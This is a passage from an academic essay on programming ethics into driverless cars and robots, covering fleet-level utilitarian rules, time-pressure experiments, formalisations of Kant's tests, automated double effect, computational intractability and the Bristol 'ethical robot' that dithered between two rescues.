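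Real planning software also chooses among paths in scenes that nobody described in advance. In *Response*, a reply to a critic of their work on driving decisions, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) argue that road situations are almost never typical and differ by degrees. They say that any fixed set of categories would miss some combinations of circumstances, draw arbitrary lines between them or grow too large for anyone to understand fully.

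Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, want to leave some values open as well. They separate "hard" ethics, the fixed limits set by law and safety, from "soft" ethics, the choices left within those limits. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules are fixed, but people can reasonably disagree about how much the drone may disturb wildlife or record the neighbours to collect better data, and their views may change with the season. They therefore want designers to specify how the machine learns people's preferences, detects conflicts between them and revises its behaviour. The machine would then negotiate trade-offs among the people it affects. The paper proposes a research agenda, and they have not built such a drone.

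Autili and colleagues' argument is persuasive for drones that can gather preferences over weeks, but it doesn't apply to the last second before a crash. Nobody can negotiate with a pedestrian in 200 milliseconds, and their own proposal includes safety among the fixed limits. They use "run time" to cover a machine's whole working life. A town could use a system like theirs to change how slowly cars pass its schools, but the cars would still have their instructions long before a child ran into the road.

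Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld are right about who is responsible, and their opponents are right that something remains to be selected at run time. The two views are compatible. Suppose a woman leaves her house to whichever grandchild lives nearest when she dies. She made the decision, even if she never knew who would get the house. Engineers who write an explicit rule are in her position, but those who train a network choose examples and rewards and can't tell from the network what rule it has learned. They are more like a woman who tells her lawyer some stories about fair bequests and lets him draw his own conclusions. She has decided to trust him, as the engineers decide to release the network, but she could hardly be said to have decided who gets the house.

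People have to be able to use a moral theory when they design the car, to choose its rules or rewards. The car's computer doesn't have to apply the theory itself, but it has to be able to carry out what they chose in the time available.

### Choosing for a million cars

The same software goes into every car of a model, so engineers choose for the whole fleet at once. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, point out that a situation very unlikely for one car becomes likely across a fleet. An emergency that a single car would meet once in 10,000 years happens to a million cars about 100 times a year. Hare wanted people to choose rules for the situations they are likely to meet and was impatient with far-fetched examples, but fewer examples are far-fetched for a fleet.

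A utilitarian who has to choose a rule $r$ for the fleet would compare totals of the form

$$W(r) = \sum_s n_r(s)\,u(r(s), s).$$

Here $n_r(s)$ is how many times a year the fleet meets situation $s$ if it follows rule $r$, $r(s)$ is what a car does in that situation, and $u$ is the resulting well-being. If a car could tell all situations apart, and the rule did not affect how often each one arose, the best rule would be to perform the best act every time. Choosing a rule would then be no different from judging acts one by one.

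A car whose sensors can't distinguish a crouching child from a rubbish bag has to treat them alike. Judged only by its results, swerving into a ditch to avoid a bag is the wrong act, but the rule that leads to it may be the best one available.

Rules also affect what people do. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld warn that if cars minimise injuries by steering towards the best-protected vehicle when they can't avoid a collision, people would have a reason to buy less safe cars. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 times a year a car in the fleet has to hit either a sturdy car, whose occupant has a 1 per cent chance of dying, or a flimsy one, whose occupant has a 3 per cent chance. Always hitting the sturdy car saves about 20 lives a year. Suppose also that owners of sturdy cars have 100,000 other crashes a year, with the same risks. If 2 per cent of those owners switch to flimsy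 cars because of the rule, about 40 more people die in those crashes each year.

In any single collision, hitting the sturdy car still does the least harm, because one collision won't change what people buy. So if an act is right only when it has the best results, a fleet that follows the best rule will sometimes act wrongly. Some utilitarians avoid this by judging an act by the results of a general rule that requires acts of that kind, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as a form of consequentialism. Others can keep the original criterion and apply it to the engineer's act of releasing the software, whose results include every crash the fleet will have. The engineer may therefore act rightly by releasing software that will sometimes make a car do the wrong thing. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should recommend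 a decision procedure dominated by rules, so both groups might well install the same software.

Moving from judging single acts to judging rules also strengthens a complaint about fairness. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe six people who walk into the street without looking, in front of a car that can spare them only by seriously injuring its passenger or a pedestrian on the pavement. Accidents often hurt people who did nothing wrong, and that can be bad luck, but it is harder to call it that when the manufacturer has programmed the car in advance to sacrifice a careful person to protect careless ones. A utilitarian can count people's resentment and changed behaviour among the rule's effects, but the complaint is that the rule would be unfair even if it did more good overall.

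### What haste does to people

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think a human driver, unlike the car, can weigh reasons within seconds and without words, as images of the alternatives flash before her. In a related 2017 experiment, Sütfeld and colleagues put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles came out of fog, one in each lane, and the participants had to choose which to hit. The 17 possible obstacles included objects, animals, adults, children and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Participants could change lanes with the arrow keys until about 15 metres before impact, but they couldn't brake. They had 4 seconds to choose in one block of nine trials and 1 second in another.

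The results from the empty lanes are the easiest to interpret, because nobody had a reason to hit an obstacle when the other lane was free. People hit the obstacle in 2.8 per cent of these trials when they had 4 seconds, and in 12.0 per cent when they had 1 second. Each participant typically saw an empty lane once per block, so these rates amount to roughly 3 slips with 4 seconds and 12 with 1 second.

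The researchers also fitted a model that assigns each obstacle a single value and predicts that people will usually spare the more valuable one. It predicted about 92 per cent of the choices made in 4 seconds and 81 per cent of those made in 1 second. Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that haste makes people less consistent, and that algorithms may be largely preferable to people under high time pressure. But they acknowledge that they can't tell whether hurried people judge differently or only make more errors. If slips were as common in the other trials as in those with an empty lane, they would explain most of the drop, lowering the model's accuracy to about 84 per cent. The researchers had also excluded three people who went against the model in more than half of their trials, which makes the remaining participants look more consistent than the full group was.

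People were slightly reluctant to change lanes when they had 4 seconds, but not when they had 1, so haste didn't push them towards inaction. An influential theory in psychology links quick, emotional reactions to rules against causing harm, and slower reasoning to saving the greatest number. An earlier experiment by Suter and Hertwig, which Sütfeld and colleagues cite, fits that theory better. People who had to answer within 8 seconds made fewer utilitarian choices in cases like the footbridge than people who had to think for 3 minutes. Both periods are far longer than an emergency on the road.

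Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, tested the effect of time limits again with 93 participants who chose between people of different ages. Limits of 1.2 or 1.6 seconds weakened the preference for sparing the young over the old, compared with limits of about 4 seconds. The study found evidence against any effect of time pressure on people's reluctance to change lanes, so the earlier finding may have been a fluke. In a separate study of 85 people, those with unlimited time chose much like those with about 4 seconds, although some comparisons were inconclusive. At least 72 per cent of the answers given without a limit came within about 4 seconds anyway.

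People can make a fairly predictable choice in one second when they know that a choice is coming, but they make more mistakes. These experiments don't show that an algorithm would do better, because they didn't measure its error rate on the same scenes. A car's computer won't press the wrong key under stress, but it can misidentify what is in front of it, as the hurried participants may also have done. A planner that runs ten times a second gets about 40 observations of a child who is visible for 4 seconds but only 3 of a child who is visible for 0.3 seconds, so it has less evidence for identifying the second child, however fast it computes.

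In a commentary on the 2017 experiment, Keeling (2017) asked why engineers should care what people do in a virtual crash. Car designers aren't in a crash when they design a car, so they can think properly, and he suggested that they start from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism. Sütfeld and colleagues replied that the results were similar at both speeds and that people with 4 seconds largely agreed with one another. They added that philosophers haven't agreed on which theory is best, and that engineers could start with the measured values and then correct them to fit the law or a theory.

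Keeling has the stronger argument about haste. Similar choices after 1 second and after 4 are weak evidence of what the same people would think after a month, and agreement can reflect a shared prejudice. In the 2019 studies, participants spared children in about 90 per cent of cases and elderly people in about 10. But Sütfeld and colleagues are right that utilitarianism doesn't include a measure of harm. An engineer who wants a car to do the least harm still needs a number for how bad a broken leg is compared with a death. She will have to get that number from people, but she can ask them when they aren't in a hurry.

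## Can Kant's tests be run by a machine?

Kant's tests don't need a number for how bad a broken leg is compared with a death, which ought to make them easier to program than utilitarianism. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) gives a similar reason for starting with Kant. A program that adds up consequences needs more data and time as an act affects more people, whereas the act's maxim has the same form however many people it affects. Computer scientists have written programs for both the universal-law test and the ban on using people as mere means. These programs work on short descriptions prepared by a person, and much of the difficulty is in turning a real road scene into such a description.

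### One swerve, two maxims

Suppose a driverless car is carrying one passenger when an oncoming motorcyclist skids into its lane. The car can't stop in time. If it stays in its lane, the crash will probably kill the motorcyclist and injure the passenger. The only other space is the pavement, where a man is walking. The car swerves and hits him.

To apply the universal-law test, somebody first has to state the maxim. At least two fit this swerve:

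- **Avoiding:** when I am about to hit someone, I will swerve, in order to miss the nearest person.
- **Shielding:** when my passenger is in danger, I will swerve into a bystander, in order to protect my passenger.

The tester then looks for a contradiction in conception by imagining a world in which every car acts on the maxim. On one interpretation, the maxim fails if the act would become impossible in that world, as the borrower's false promise would. No swerve fails this way, because turning a wheel doesn't depend on anyone's trust. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends a practical interpretation, on which the maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose. She writes that someone who universalises such a maxim would "in effect will the thwarting" of that purpose.

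The avoiding maxim passes this step because a car could still miss the nearest person by swerving, even if every other car did the same. The shielding maxim also passes if "protect" means getting the passenger through this crash, since hitting a pedestrian would still do that. But if it means keeping her safe in general, universal shielding may defeat the purpose, because once she got out of the car she would be a bystander among cars that hit bystanders to protect their passengers.

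The last step is to look for a contradiction in the will. A conceivable world can still defeat something any rational agent has to want, such as staying alive. Shielding arguably fails here even if it has only the narrower purpose, because anyone who walks beside a road needs cars not to do it. Avoiding is harder to fault because, for all anyone knows beforehand, they are as likely to be in front of the car as beside it. A law that moves the danger from one place to the other therefore doesn't clearly make them worse off.

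The same turn of the wheel therefore seems permissible when described as avoiding and forbidden when described as shielding, though both descriptions are true. The first description passes partly because it leaves out the man on the pavement.

Kantians call a deliberate version of this trick tailoring. Singh's example is a man who resolves to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. His maxim passes, presumably because so few people share the name that lenders would go on trusting everyone else. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, points out that someone could truthfully describe a murder as destroying a collection of cells, and a maxim worded that way might also pass.

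Kant gives limited help in choosing between descriptions. In *Maxims*, Mandle (2023) says that Kant's account of maxims "remains obscure" and proposes understanding them as causal laws that explain what an agent does. This suggests that engineers could check a description at design time by rerunning the scene in simulation with nobody in the car. If the car still swerves, protecting a passenger doesn't explain the swerve, so "shielding" is the wrong description. If it swerves only with someone on board, "avoiding" is the wrong description. But this check doesn't tell engineers how much detail the description should include. The bystander is also a man on a pavement and perhaps an adult over 60, and each description gives a different universal law.

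### Three attempts at the universal-law test

Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways a computer might apply the test. It could deduce from the facts whether a maxim is consistent. It could use a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact, such as ice on the road, can overturn an earlier conclusion, such as that a swerve will work. Or it could treat a maxim like a new belief and check how well it fits with the existing ones. According to Bentzen and Lindner (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Powers gave no details of a formalisation or a program, so no one could prove results about his approach or measure its speed.

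*Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that such a consistency test "may be vacuous", because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. Neither description of the swerve contradicts itself, so both would pass a test of consistency alone.

Singh wrote a working program. It runs in Isabelle, software that helps people construct and check proofs, and adds 100 lines of code to an existing logic of obligation. A maxim is a triple $M = (C, A, G)$ of circumstances, act and goal. An agent wills the maxim if they do $A$ whenever $C$ holds. The maxim is effective if the goal comes about when the agent wills it and not otherwise. Singh then adds Kant's rule as an axiom:

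$$(\text{everyone wills } M \rightarrow M \text{ is not effective}) \rightarrow M \text{ is prohibited}.$$

The program proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. For this, Singh had to define a lie as a falsehood whose goal requires someone to believe it, and a joke as one whose goal doesn't. Singh also had to assume that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. These definitions and this assumption leave little for the program to prove. However, the software did reveal a problem that Singh hadn't found in the philosophical literature, and it is the kind of fault engineers would want to discover during design. Kant's rule leads to inconsistency if it covers maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as eating breakfast in order to eat breakfast when one eats breakfast.

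The program also proves that a person may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Singh follows Korsgaard's argument that the murderer is hiding his intentions, so the person is lying to a liar. Singh entered several assumptions about what people believe when they suspect a lie, but according to a comment in the proof, they weren't used because they were too weak to produce a prohibition. The lie was permissible because nothing Singh had entered ruled it out. A car's maxim could pass for the same reason if nobody had entered the fact that would prohibit it.

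Singh checked the program against eight tests of faithfulness to Kant. It passes all eight, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two and the original logic passes none. Singh chose the tests and used them while writing the program, so the perfect score mainly shows that it does what Singh intended. Singh reports no running times and calls the system "not yet ready for deployment". The program cannot turn a real situation into a maxim. Singh gives the example of a drone that might bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. Before the program could judge the attack, something would have to decide that the hospital belongs in the maxim.

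Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, from April 2026, represents causes and purposes in more detail. One of its examples is Karli, who falsely promises to repay Jan because she wants money to travel. The logic replaces the names with variables, so the universal law is that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to someone. Olson then derives a contradiction:

1. Karli wills the universal law. Someone else also wants money to travel, so Karli wills a world in which people make false promises.
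2. Nobody in that world believes promises, so she wills that promising doesn't bring in money.
3. By acting on her maxim, she also wills that her own promise does bring in money.

Olson has to supply three premises: someone else wants money to travel, a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. The last is much too strong, since people make false promises every day and banks still lend. It would make Karli's plan fail in the actual world, before anyone universalised it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most".

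Olson also proves that Karli may not murder a rival to get a job, and that she may not gain leisure by refusing ever to help others. The proof about helping derives a contradiction in the will from the fact that nobody stays alive without help and a rule that whoever wills anything must be alive. A car isn't alive, so under this rule it can't will anything and has no maxim to test. Someone would have to enter the engineer or the passenger as the agent instead.

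Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim so that it can't be tailored. This rules out John Doe's excuse, but it creates a serious problem on the road. If the maxim is to swerve onto the pavement to miss a motorcyclist, the universal law would send every car avoiding a motorcyclist onto the pavement, even when he is riding safely in his own lane. Olson plans to look for a safe way to restore the context.

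Olson writes out the proofs but gives no running times. A program would find it particularly hard to show that a maxim is permitted. The logic forbids a maxim if a contradiction follows from it and permits it otherwise. A program can show that a maxim is forbidden by finding the contradiction, but to show that it is permitted, the program has to rule out every possible proof of one, and no general method is certain to finish doing that in a logic this expressive. If a car's computer has found no contradiction after 200 milliseconds, the maxim may be permissible or the search may have been too short.

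But maxims are general, so engineers can run this search at design time. The ban on treating people merely as means is harder to apply in advance, because whether a choice violates it depends on who is standing where and what hitting them would accomplish.

### Is the man on the pavement a means?

Bentzen and Lindner wrote a program that checks whether an action breaks Kant's ban on treating people merely as means. They say they aimed to show that Kant's ideas could be useful for machines, not to get close to a correct interpretation of him. A user enters the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, the goals of each action, and whom each event helps or harms. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits her and none of them harms her. The action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

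The program forbids false promises, as Kant did. It also forbids Bob to give Alice flowers solely to please Celia, because Alice's happiness isn't one of his goals. Bentzen and Lindner accept that their rule is demanding, since it requires anyone who takes a taxi to have the driver's earnings as one of their goals.

Bentzen and Lindner offer two definitions of treating someone as a means. Under the narrow definition, an action treats someone as a means if something that affects her helps bring about the goal. Under the broad definition, it does so if a direct consequence of the action affects her. Diverting the trolley is permissible under the narrow definition, since the death on the side track doesn't help save the five. It is impermissible under the broad definition, because it kills someone who doesn't benefit from the goal. Leaving the lever alone is permissible under both. Bentzen and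 Lindner let the user choose the definition. They report no running times.

The man on the pavement is in the same position as the person on the side track, because the swerve would have worked just as well if the pavement had been empty. The harm to him is therefore a side effect under the narrow definition, even if the car swerved to protect its passenger. Yet the shielding maxim seemed to fail the universal-law test. Kant regarded the universal law and the ban on mere means as formulas of a single law. If he was right, at least one of these verdicts is wrong.

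*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) identifies a means in roughly the same way as imagining the pavement empty. The doctrine of double effect is a separate principle from Kant's, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas. It permits some harmful acts if the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it as a means, and the good sufficiently outweighs the harm. The paper's program removes every statement that mentions the victim and checks whether the good result still follows. By this test, the death of the large man on the footbridge is a means, and the death on the side track is a side effect.

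The doctrine permits a harmful side effect only if the act does enough good to outweigh it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord count each death as −1 and require a net benefit greater than 0.5. Diverting a trolley from two people to one has a net benefit of 1, so their program permits it. If the swerve saves only the motorcyclist and kills the man on the pavement, the net benefit is 0 and the doctrine forbids it. If it also saves the passenger, the net benefit is 1 and the doctrine permits it.

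Of these researchers, only Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report running times. Simulating the diversion took 1.116 seconds, and checking that the death was a side effect took another 0.49. A car at 50 km/h would travel 22 metres during those two steps alone. Newer hardware might be much faster, but a busy street would need far more statements than the diversion, which needed only 39, including an instruction to save the two people. The program also cannot handle uncertainty.

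Applying the doctrine of double effect also requires access to the machine's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driving systems that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a human. One of them has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. They conclude that nobody can verify a system that reveals only its sensor inputs and its actions. An engineer who trains a single network to drive would need a way to read its goals.

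The two programs can give different answers about who is a means. Suppose a car's brakes fail on a hill, and it stops by steering into the back of a parked car, injuring a woman inside. An empty parked car would have stopped it just as well, so under Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test her injury is a side effect. But she is a means under Bentzen and Lindner's narrow definition, because the collision that stops the car also affects her. A user could reverse that answer by entering the collision and her injury as separate events, with only the injury affecting her. If the car had aimed at a pedestrian because his body would slow it down, he would be a means under both tests.

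### Must a Kantian car stay in its lane?

Engineers who want a contrast with utilitarianism sometimes take Kant to require a car to stay on course whatever happens, and one experiment with trained models labels "maintain course" as the Kantian answer. Schäfer (2023), in *AV Ethics & The Plurality of Moral Theories*, describes a version of this reading from a laboratory at Stony Brook University, where students program model cars to follow different theories. In the scenario, a vehicle with one passenger is out of control and about to hit five pedestrians. An empty car programmed to follow utilitarianism would drive into the vehicle to save them, while an empty Kantian car would stop and let the vehicle carry on towards them. Schäfer says that stopping would comply with the ban on using a person as a mere means.

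This confuses harming the passenger with using her. The five would be just as safe if the empty car stopped a vehicle with nobody in it, so her presence contributes nothing to the rescue. By Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test her injury is a side effect, and even if she died, saving five lives and losing one would meet their threshold. Bentzen and Lindner's narrow definition gives Schäfer some support, because the collision that harms the passenger also saves the pedestrians. But her vehicle is out of control, and she may need someone to stop it. If the car's goals include stopping her before something worse happens, it treats her as an end too, and the collision is permissible. For much the same reason, Bentzen and Lindner's program permits a man to amputate his own leg to save his life.

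A Kantian machine also needs a justification for doing nothing. Bentzen and Lindner consider Bob, who lets Alice drown when he could rescue her. He isn't using her, so neither definition forbids it, but Kant also thought people have a duty to help one another. They therefore add a principle that requires the agent to choose, among permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Under the narrow definition, the machine must divert the trolley, because doing so is permissible and benefits five people. Under the broad definition, it may not. A programmer can therefore make the same machine intervene or stand by if they change the definition of a means.

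The broad definition's approval of inaction also depends on how the model is worded. Bentzen and Lindner wrote that Alice drowns if there is an accident and Bob doesn't rescue her. They could have written that she drowns if there is an accident and Bob refrains. The outcomes would be the same, because Bob can only rescue her or refrain. But in the second version his refraining counts as a cause of her death, and the broad definition forbids it. Whether a car may stay in its lane could likewise depend on whether an engineer writes that it hits the child if it "doesn't swerve" or if it "stays in lane".

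Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson combine Kantian and utilitarian ideas more openly. *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative (2023)* describes their proposal that machines, perhaps including driverless cars, should follow principles of universalization and autonomy as well as a utilitarian principle.

It is hard to find a Kantian reason for the empty car not to swerve if it would damage only itself. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sets out a version of double effect that allows an agent to use harm as a means when it knows the harm will fall only on itself. The paper sketches a method of proof for such principles but reports no running times. Schäfer's students would also have an empty car with failed brakes crash into a concrete barrier to avoid hitting people on a crossing, so even in that laboratory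 a car can leave its course to spare someone.

### A car without a will

Kant distinguished between acting from duty and merely conforming to it. A shopkeeper who charges children a fair price only because it is good for business does what duty requires, but Kant thought his act had no moral worth. A car that follows an installed rule doesn't seem to act from duty either.

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens posed a dilemma for machine ethics in 2009. A Kantian moral agent has to be rational and free, so a machine that lacks either quality isn't one. But if engineers build a machine that has both, they have made a free and rational being to use as a tool, and Kant forbids treating such beings merely as means. Tonkens concluded that building a Kantian machine would violate the ethics it was supposed to follow.

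Sanwoolu, at the University of Kansas, replies that a machine can be aligned with Kant's principles without being a moral agent in his sense. People can use the universal-law test to create and check the maxims that govern its actions. This avoids Tonkens's dilemma, because engineers who only want the car to conform to duty don't have to make it free. Conformity is also enough to protect the man on the pavement, who would be no safer if the car avoided him out of respect for the moral law.

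Kant's philosophy of law supports this reply. He held that other people may enforce duties of justice whatever the agent's motive, because these duties concern outward conduct. Wright argues in *Rightful Machines* that driverless cars should resolve conflicts such as the trolley problem by a standard of justice rather than ethics. To implement this standard, Wright proposes answer set programming, which lets a computer efficiently draw conclusions that new facts can overturn.

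Even so, engineers who care only about conformity have a reason to ask about a car's purposes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's two driving systems behave identically when they have to hit either a dog or a human, but on an empty road with a dog on the verge, only one would swerve towards the dog.

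## Can the best outcome be computed before time runs out?

A utilitarian car has to find the series of acts with the best results, such as braking, easing left and braking again. The number of possible series grows quickly with each added step. Suppose the car picks one of five manoeuvres at each step: brake, speed up, steer left, steer right or carry on. There are 5 plans of one step, 25 of two steps and $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ of ten steps. A computer that takes a microsecond to score each plan would need about ten seconds to compare all the ten-step plans and about three years to compare all the twenty-step plans.

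A much faster computer could plan only a few steps further ahead. In 200 milliseconds, the current computer can score all 78,125 seven-step plans but not all 390,625 eight-step plans. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster would reach only eleven steps.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of operations needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ for a problem of size $n$. If a problem takes $n^2$ operations, doubling its size quadruples the work. Doubling the car's plans from ten steps to twenty multiplied the work by nearly ten million, and a problem that grows like this is intractable. Some problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve them in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that one such problem is telling whether an arbitrary computer program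 will ever stop.

### Which moral problems are intractable?

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies these categories to consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics. It concludes that most of the problems these theories pose are intractable, especially for a machine that has to satisfy a theory perfectly.

He introduces the difficulty with a salad bar. A diner who judges each of 30 ingredients separately makes only 30 judgments, but may choose ingredients that clash, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be sure of the best salad, the diner has to consider all 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take 34 years at one a second. Acts can also be good separately but bad together. On a wet road, braking hard may be safe, and so may steering sharply, but a car that does both at once may skid.

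Besides the number of possible plans, Stenseke finds that consequentialists face the difficulty of inferring causes from probabilities. A machine trying to work out why a cyclist is wobbling might have to consider 30 facts, each true or false, which allow over a billion combinations. Computer scientists have shown that calculating an exact probability in a network of such facts is intractable in the worst case, and so is finding an approximation that is guaranteed to be close.

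Stenseke also includes environments that change and are partly hidden, where a machine has to plan for what it may see. Suppose that after each manoeuvre a car either does or doesn't detect a child behind a parked van. Its plan has to cover both possibilities after every manoeuvre. If the car can choose among five manoeuvres at each step, there are 78,125 possible plans for three steps and about 30 billion for four. If the task has no fixed end, the problem can become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell in every case whether any plan reaches a given standard.

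Many rules are easier to apply than computing the best outcome. A car that checks a manoeuvre against 100 prohibitions makes 100 checks, and doubling the prohibitions only doubles the work. But a rule against letting anyone come to harm requires the same forecasts as utilitarianism. Stenseke traces the difficulties of duty-based ethics to general rules, strategic situations, logic and the meanings of moral terms. Two cars that meet at a narrow bridge are in a strategic situation, since what each should do depends on what the other will do.

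Some rules are undecidable. For example, a hospital might forbid its staff to install any program that would ever switch off a patient's ventilator. No method can apply this rule correctly to every possible program, because such a method would also solve Turing's halting problem. Engineers can avoid this by accepting only programs written in a restricted form that they know how to check. They will reject some harmless programs, but no program they accept will switch off a ventilator.

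For virtue ethics, Stenseke argues that the difficulty lies in learning. If 20 yes-or-no features can matter morally, there are 1,048,576 possible situations. A learner that assumes nothing about how they are related has to see an example of every one. In practice, a learner assumes that similar situations call for similar responses, so it needs far fewer examples, provided its measure of similarity is right.

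Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He means that no machine could find the best act in every situation a theory covers, using a realistic amount of time and memory. He thinks the analysis also bears on human morality, so it is no reason to prefer a human driver. It also doesn't refute utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness, if Bales was right that a criterion needn't also be a procedure for making decisions.

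Part of the conclusion also rests on a conjecture. Many of these problems are at least as hard as any in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are slow to solve, but nobody has proved it. The undecidability results don't depend on that conjecture.

### Good answers before the deadline

Intractability describes the worst cases, and a program may solve the cases that arise in practice much faster. Suppose the car's program has found a plan that hits nobody, and speeding up at the first step would hit a child. It can discard all 1,953,125 ten-step plans that begin by speeding up without scoring them, and it will still find the best plan. A car about to crash also has fewer real alternatives than there are plans. Its tyres can't follow a plan that switches between steering left and right every tenth of a second,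 and many of the remaining plans lead to almost the same place.

A machine can also do well without finding the best plan. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a test in which a small robot had to get down a corridor among five others moving at random. Every half second, it simulated what would happen if it took various actions. According to Robohub's *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, it ran only 8 to 10 simulations per time-step on average. This was enough to cut the "danger ratio", which reflects how often another robot came too close, from about 20 per cent to zero, though the robot travelled a little further as a result.

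Computer scientists have developed anytime algorithms for problems with a deadline. These algorithms have a usable answer from the start and improve it as time allows. Chess programs commonly work this way. A program looks one move ahead and stores the best move it finds, then looks two moves ahead, then three. When its time runs out, it plays the best move from the last search it completed.

A car could work up from the bottom of Smith's list of decision guides in the same way. It would start to brake in a straight line, then compare plans of one step, two steps and so on. At a microsecond per plan, all the searches up to seven steps would take 98 milliseconds, and the seven-step search would take 78 of those, so starting with short plans wastes little time. After 200 milliseconds the eight-step search would still be unfinished, and the car would use the seven-step answer.

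A plan computed in time can still be a bad one. If the car plans only seven steps ahead, the plan that looks best may put it in front of a lorry at the ninth. If the plan keeps changing after the car has started to follow it, the car can lose more by switching than it gains from the better plan.

### The robot that kept changing course

An experiment in Bristol showed how damaging this can be. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, programmed a small wheeled robot to keep others from falling into a hole. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square in an arena about two metres across. Robots of the same type stood in for people. They steered around obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, so the first robot could save one by moving into its path and making it turn away.

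The guardian had half a second for each decision. In that time, a simulator on a nearby laptop could simulate 300 seconds, because it ran about 600 times faster than real time. Each forecast covered the next ten seconds, so the simulator could test about 30 actions, each a move to a different point around the hole and the guardian's own goal.

Winfield and colleagues explain the rule with a simpler case that has four actions. They score a safe outcome 0, a low-speed collision 4 and someone falling in 10. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. It will therefore collide with someone at low speed to prevent a fall.

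With one robot to protect, the guardian succeeded in every run. The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at once, from equal distances. In 33 runs, the guardian saved both 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) says there was clearly time to save one in the runs where both were lost. The guardian would dither, in Winfield's term, setting off towards one robot, turning almost immediately towards the other and ending up too late for either.

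The program started over every half second and kept no record of the rescue it had begun. When the two rescues were almost equally good, a small change in any robot's position could reverse the choice. The successes were partly luck, because no two runs started exactly alike and the simulator sometimes detected danger to one robot first, which gave the guardian time to reach it.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing which of the two to rescue, but they thought it should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. This seems too cautious. A utilitarian would be indifferent between two equally good rescues, and anyone worried about fairness could have the robot toss a coin and keep to the result. Few ethicists would prefer to lose both. Leaving the rule out was also a design choice, and in 14 runs it led to the robot saving neither.

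In their workshop slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) considered having the robot stick to its first decision, but called this "just as bad". In their experiment it would probably have been better, because the guardian robot never failed when it had only one other robot to save. Their objection is stronger when circumstances change. If the first person stops at the edge by herself, a robot that can't reconsider will keep heading towards her while the other person falls in.

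A compromise is to let the robot switch only when the gain is large enough to be worth the delay. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used such a margin in a humanoid robot. About once a second, the robot compared up to five destinations, leaving out any it couldn't reach in time. It switched to the best one only if that scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. Their four experiments had at most one robot in danger, so they don't show whether the margin would stop a robot from wavering between two rescues. It might make things worse, because if two rescues tied, neither would lead by 0.2, and the rule as written could leave the robot heading for its original goal.

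Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that the later robot considered fewer options for practical reasons. They surveyed the main systems that engineers had built to reason about ethics and found that most involved some compromise to work in real time. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, said there were still no ethical robots in real-world use.

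Engineers can at least check a robot's priorities before they release it. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the guardian's program so that a computer could examine every case. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. The check proved that the program would choose an action that let a person fall only if every other action would too.

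They also ran the program on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. About 72 per cent of the time, one of the two people on the grid still fell into the hole, because the robot's first move put the hole between itself and that person. The robot saved everyone it had a safe path to. But it could cross the grid in a single move, so it could never turn back halfway. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the failure seen in the wheeled robot.

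### Rescuing whoever is nearby

Winfield's guardian reconsidered too often, but a machine can also fail because it doesn't look far enough ahead. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026) illustrates this with a simulation that compared several kinds of rescue vehicle in 1,000 randomly generated scenes. Each scene was a 20-by-20 grid with five people to rescue and five danger zones. A user assigned the vehicle one of the five people. Each person had to be picked up within 45 units of time, and the vehicle could carry two at once.

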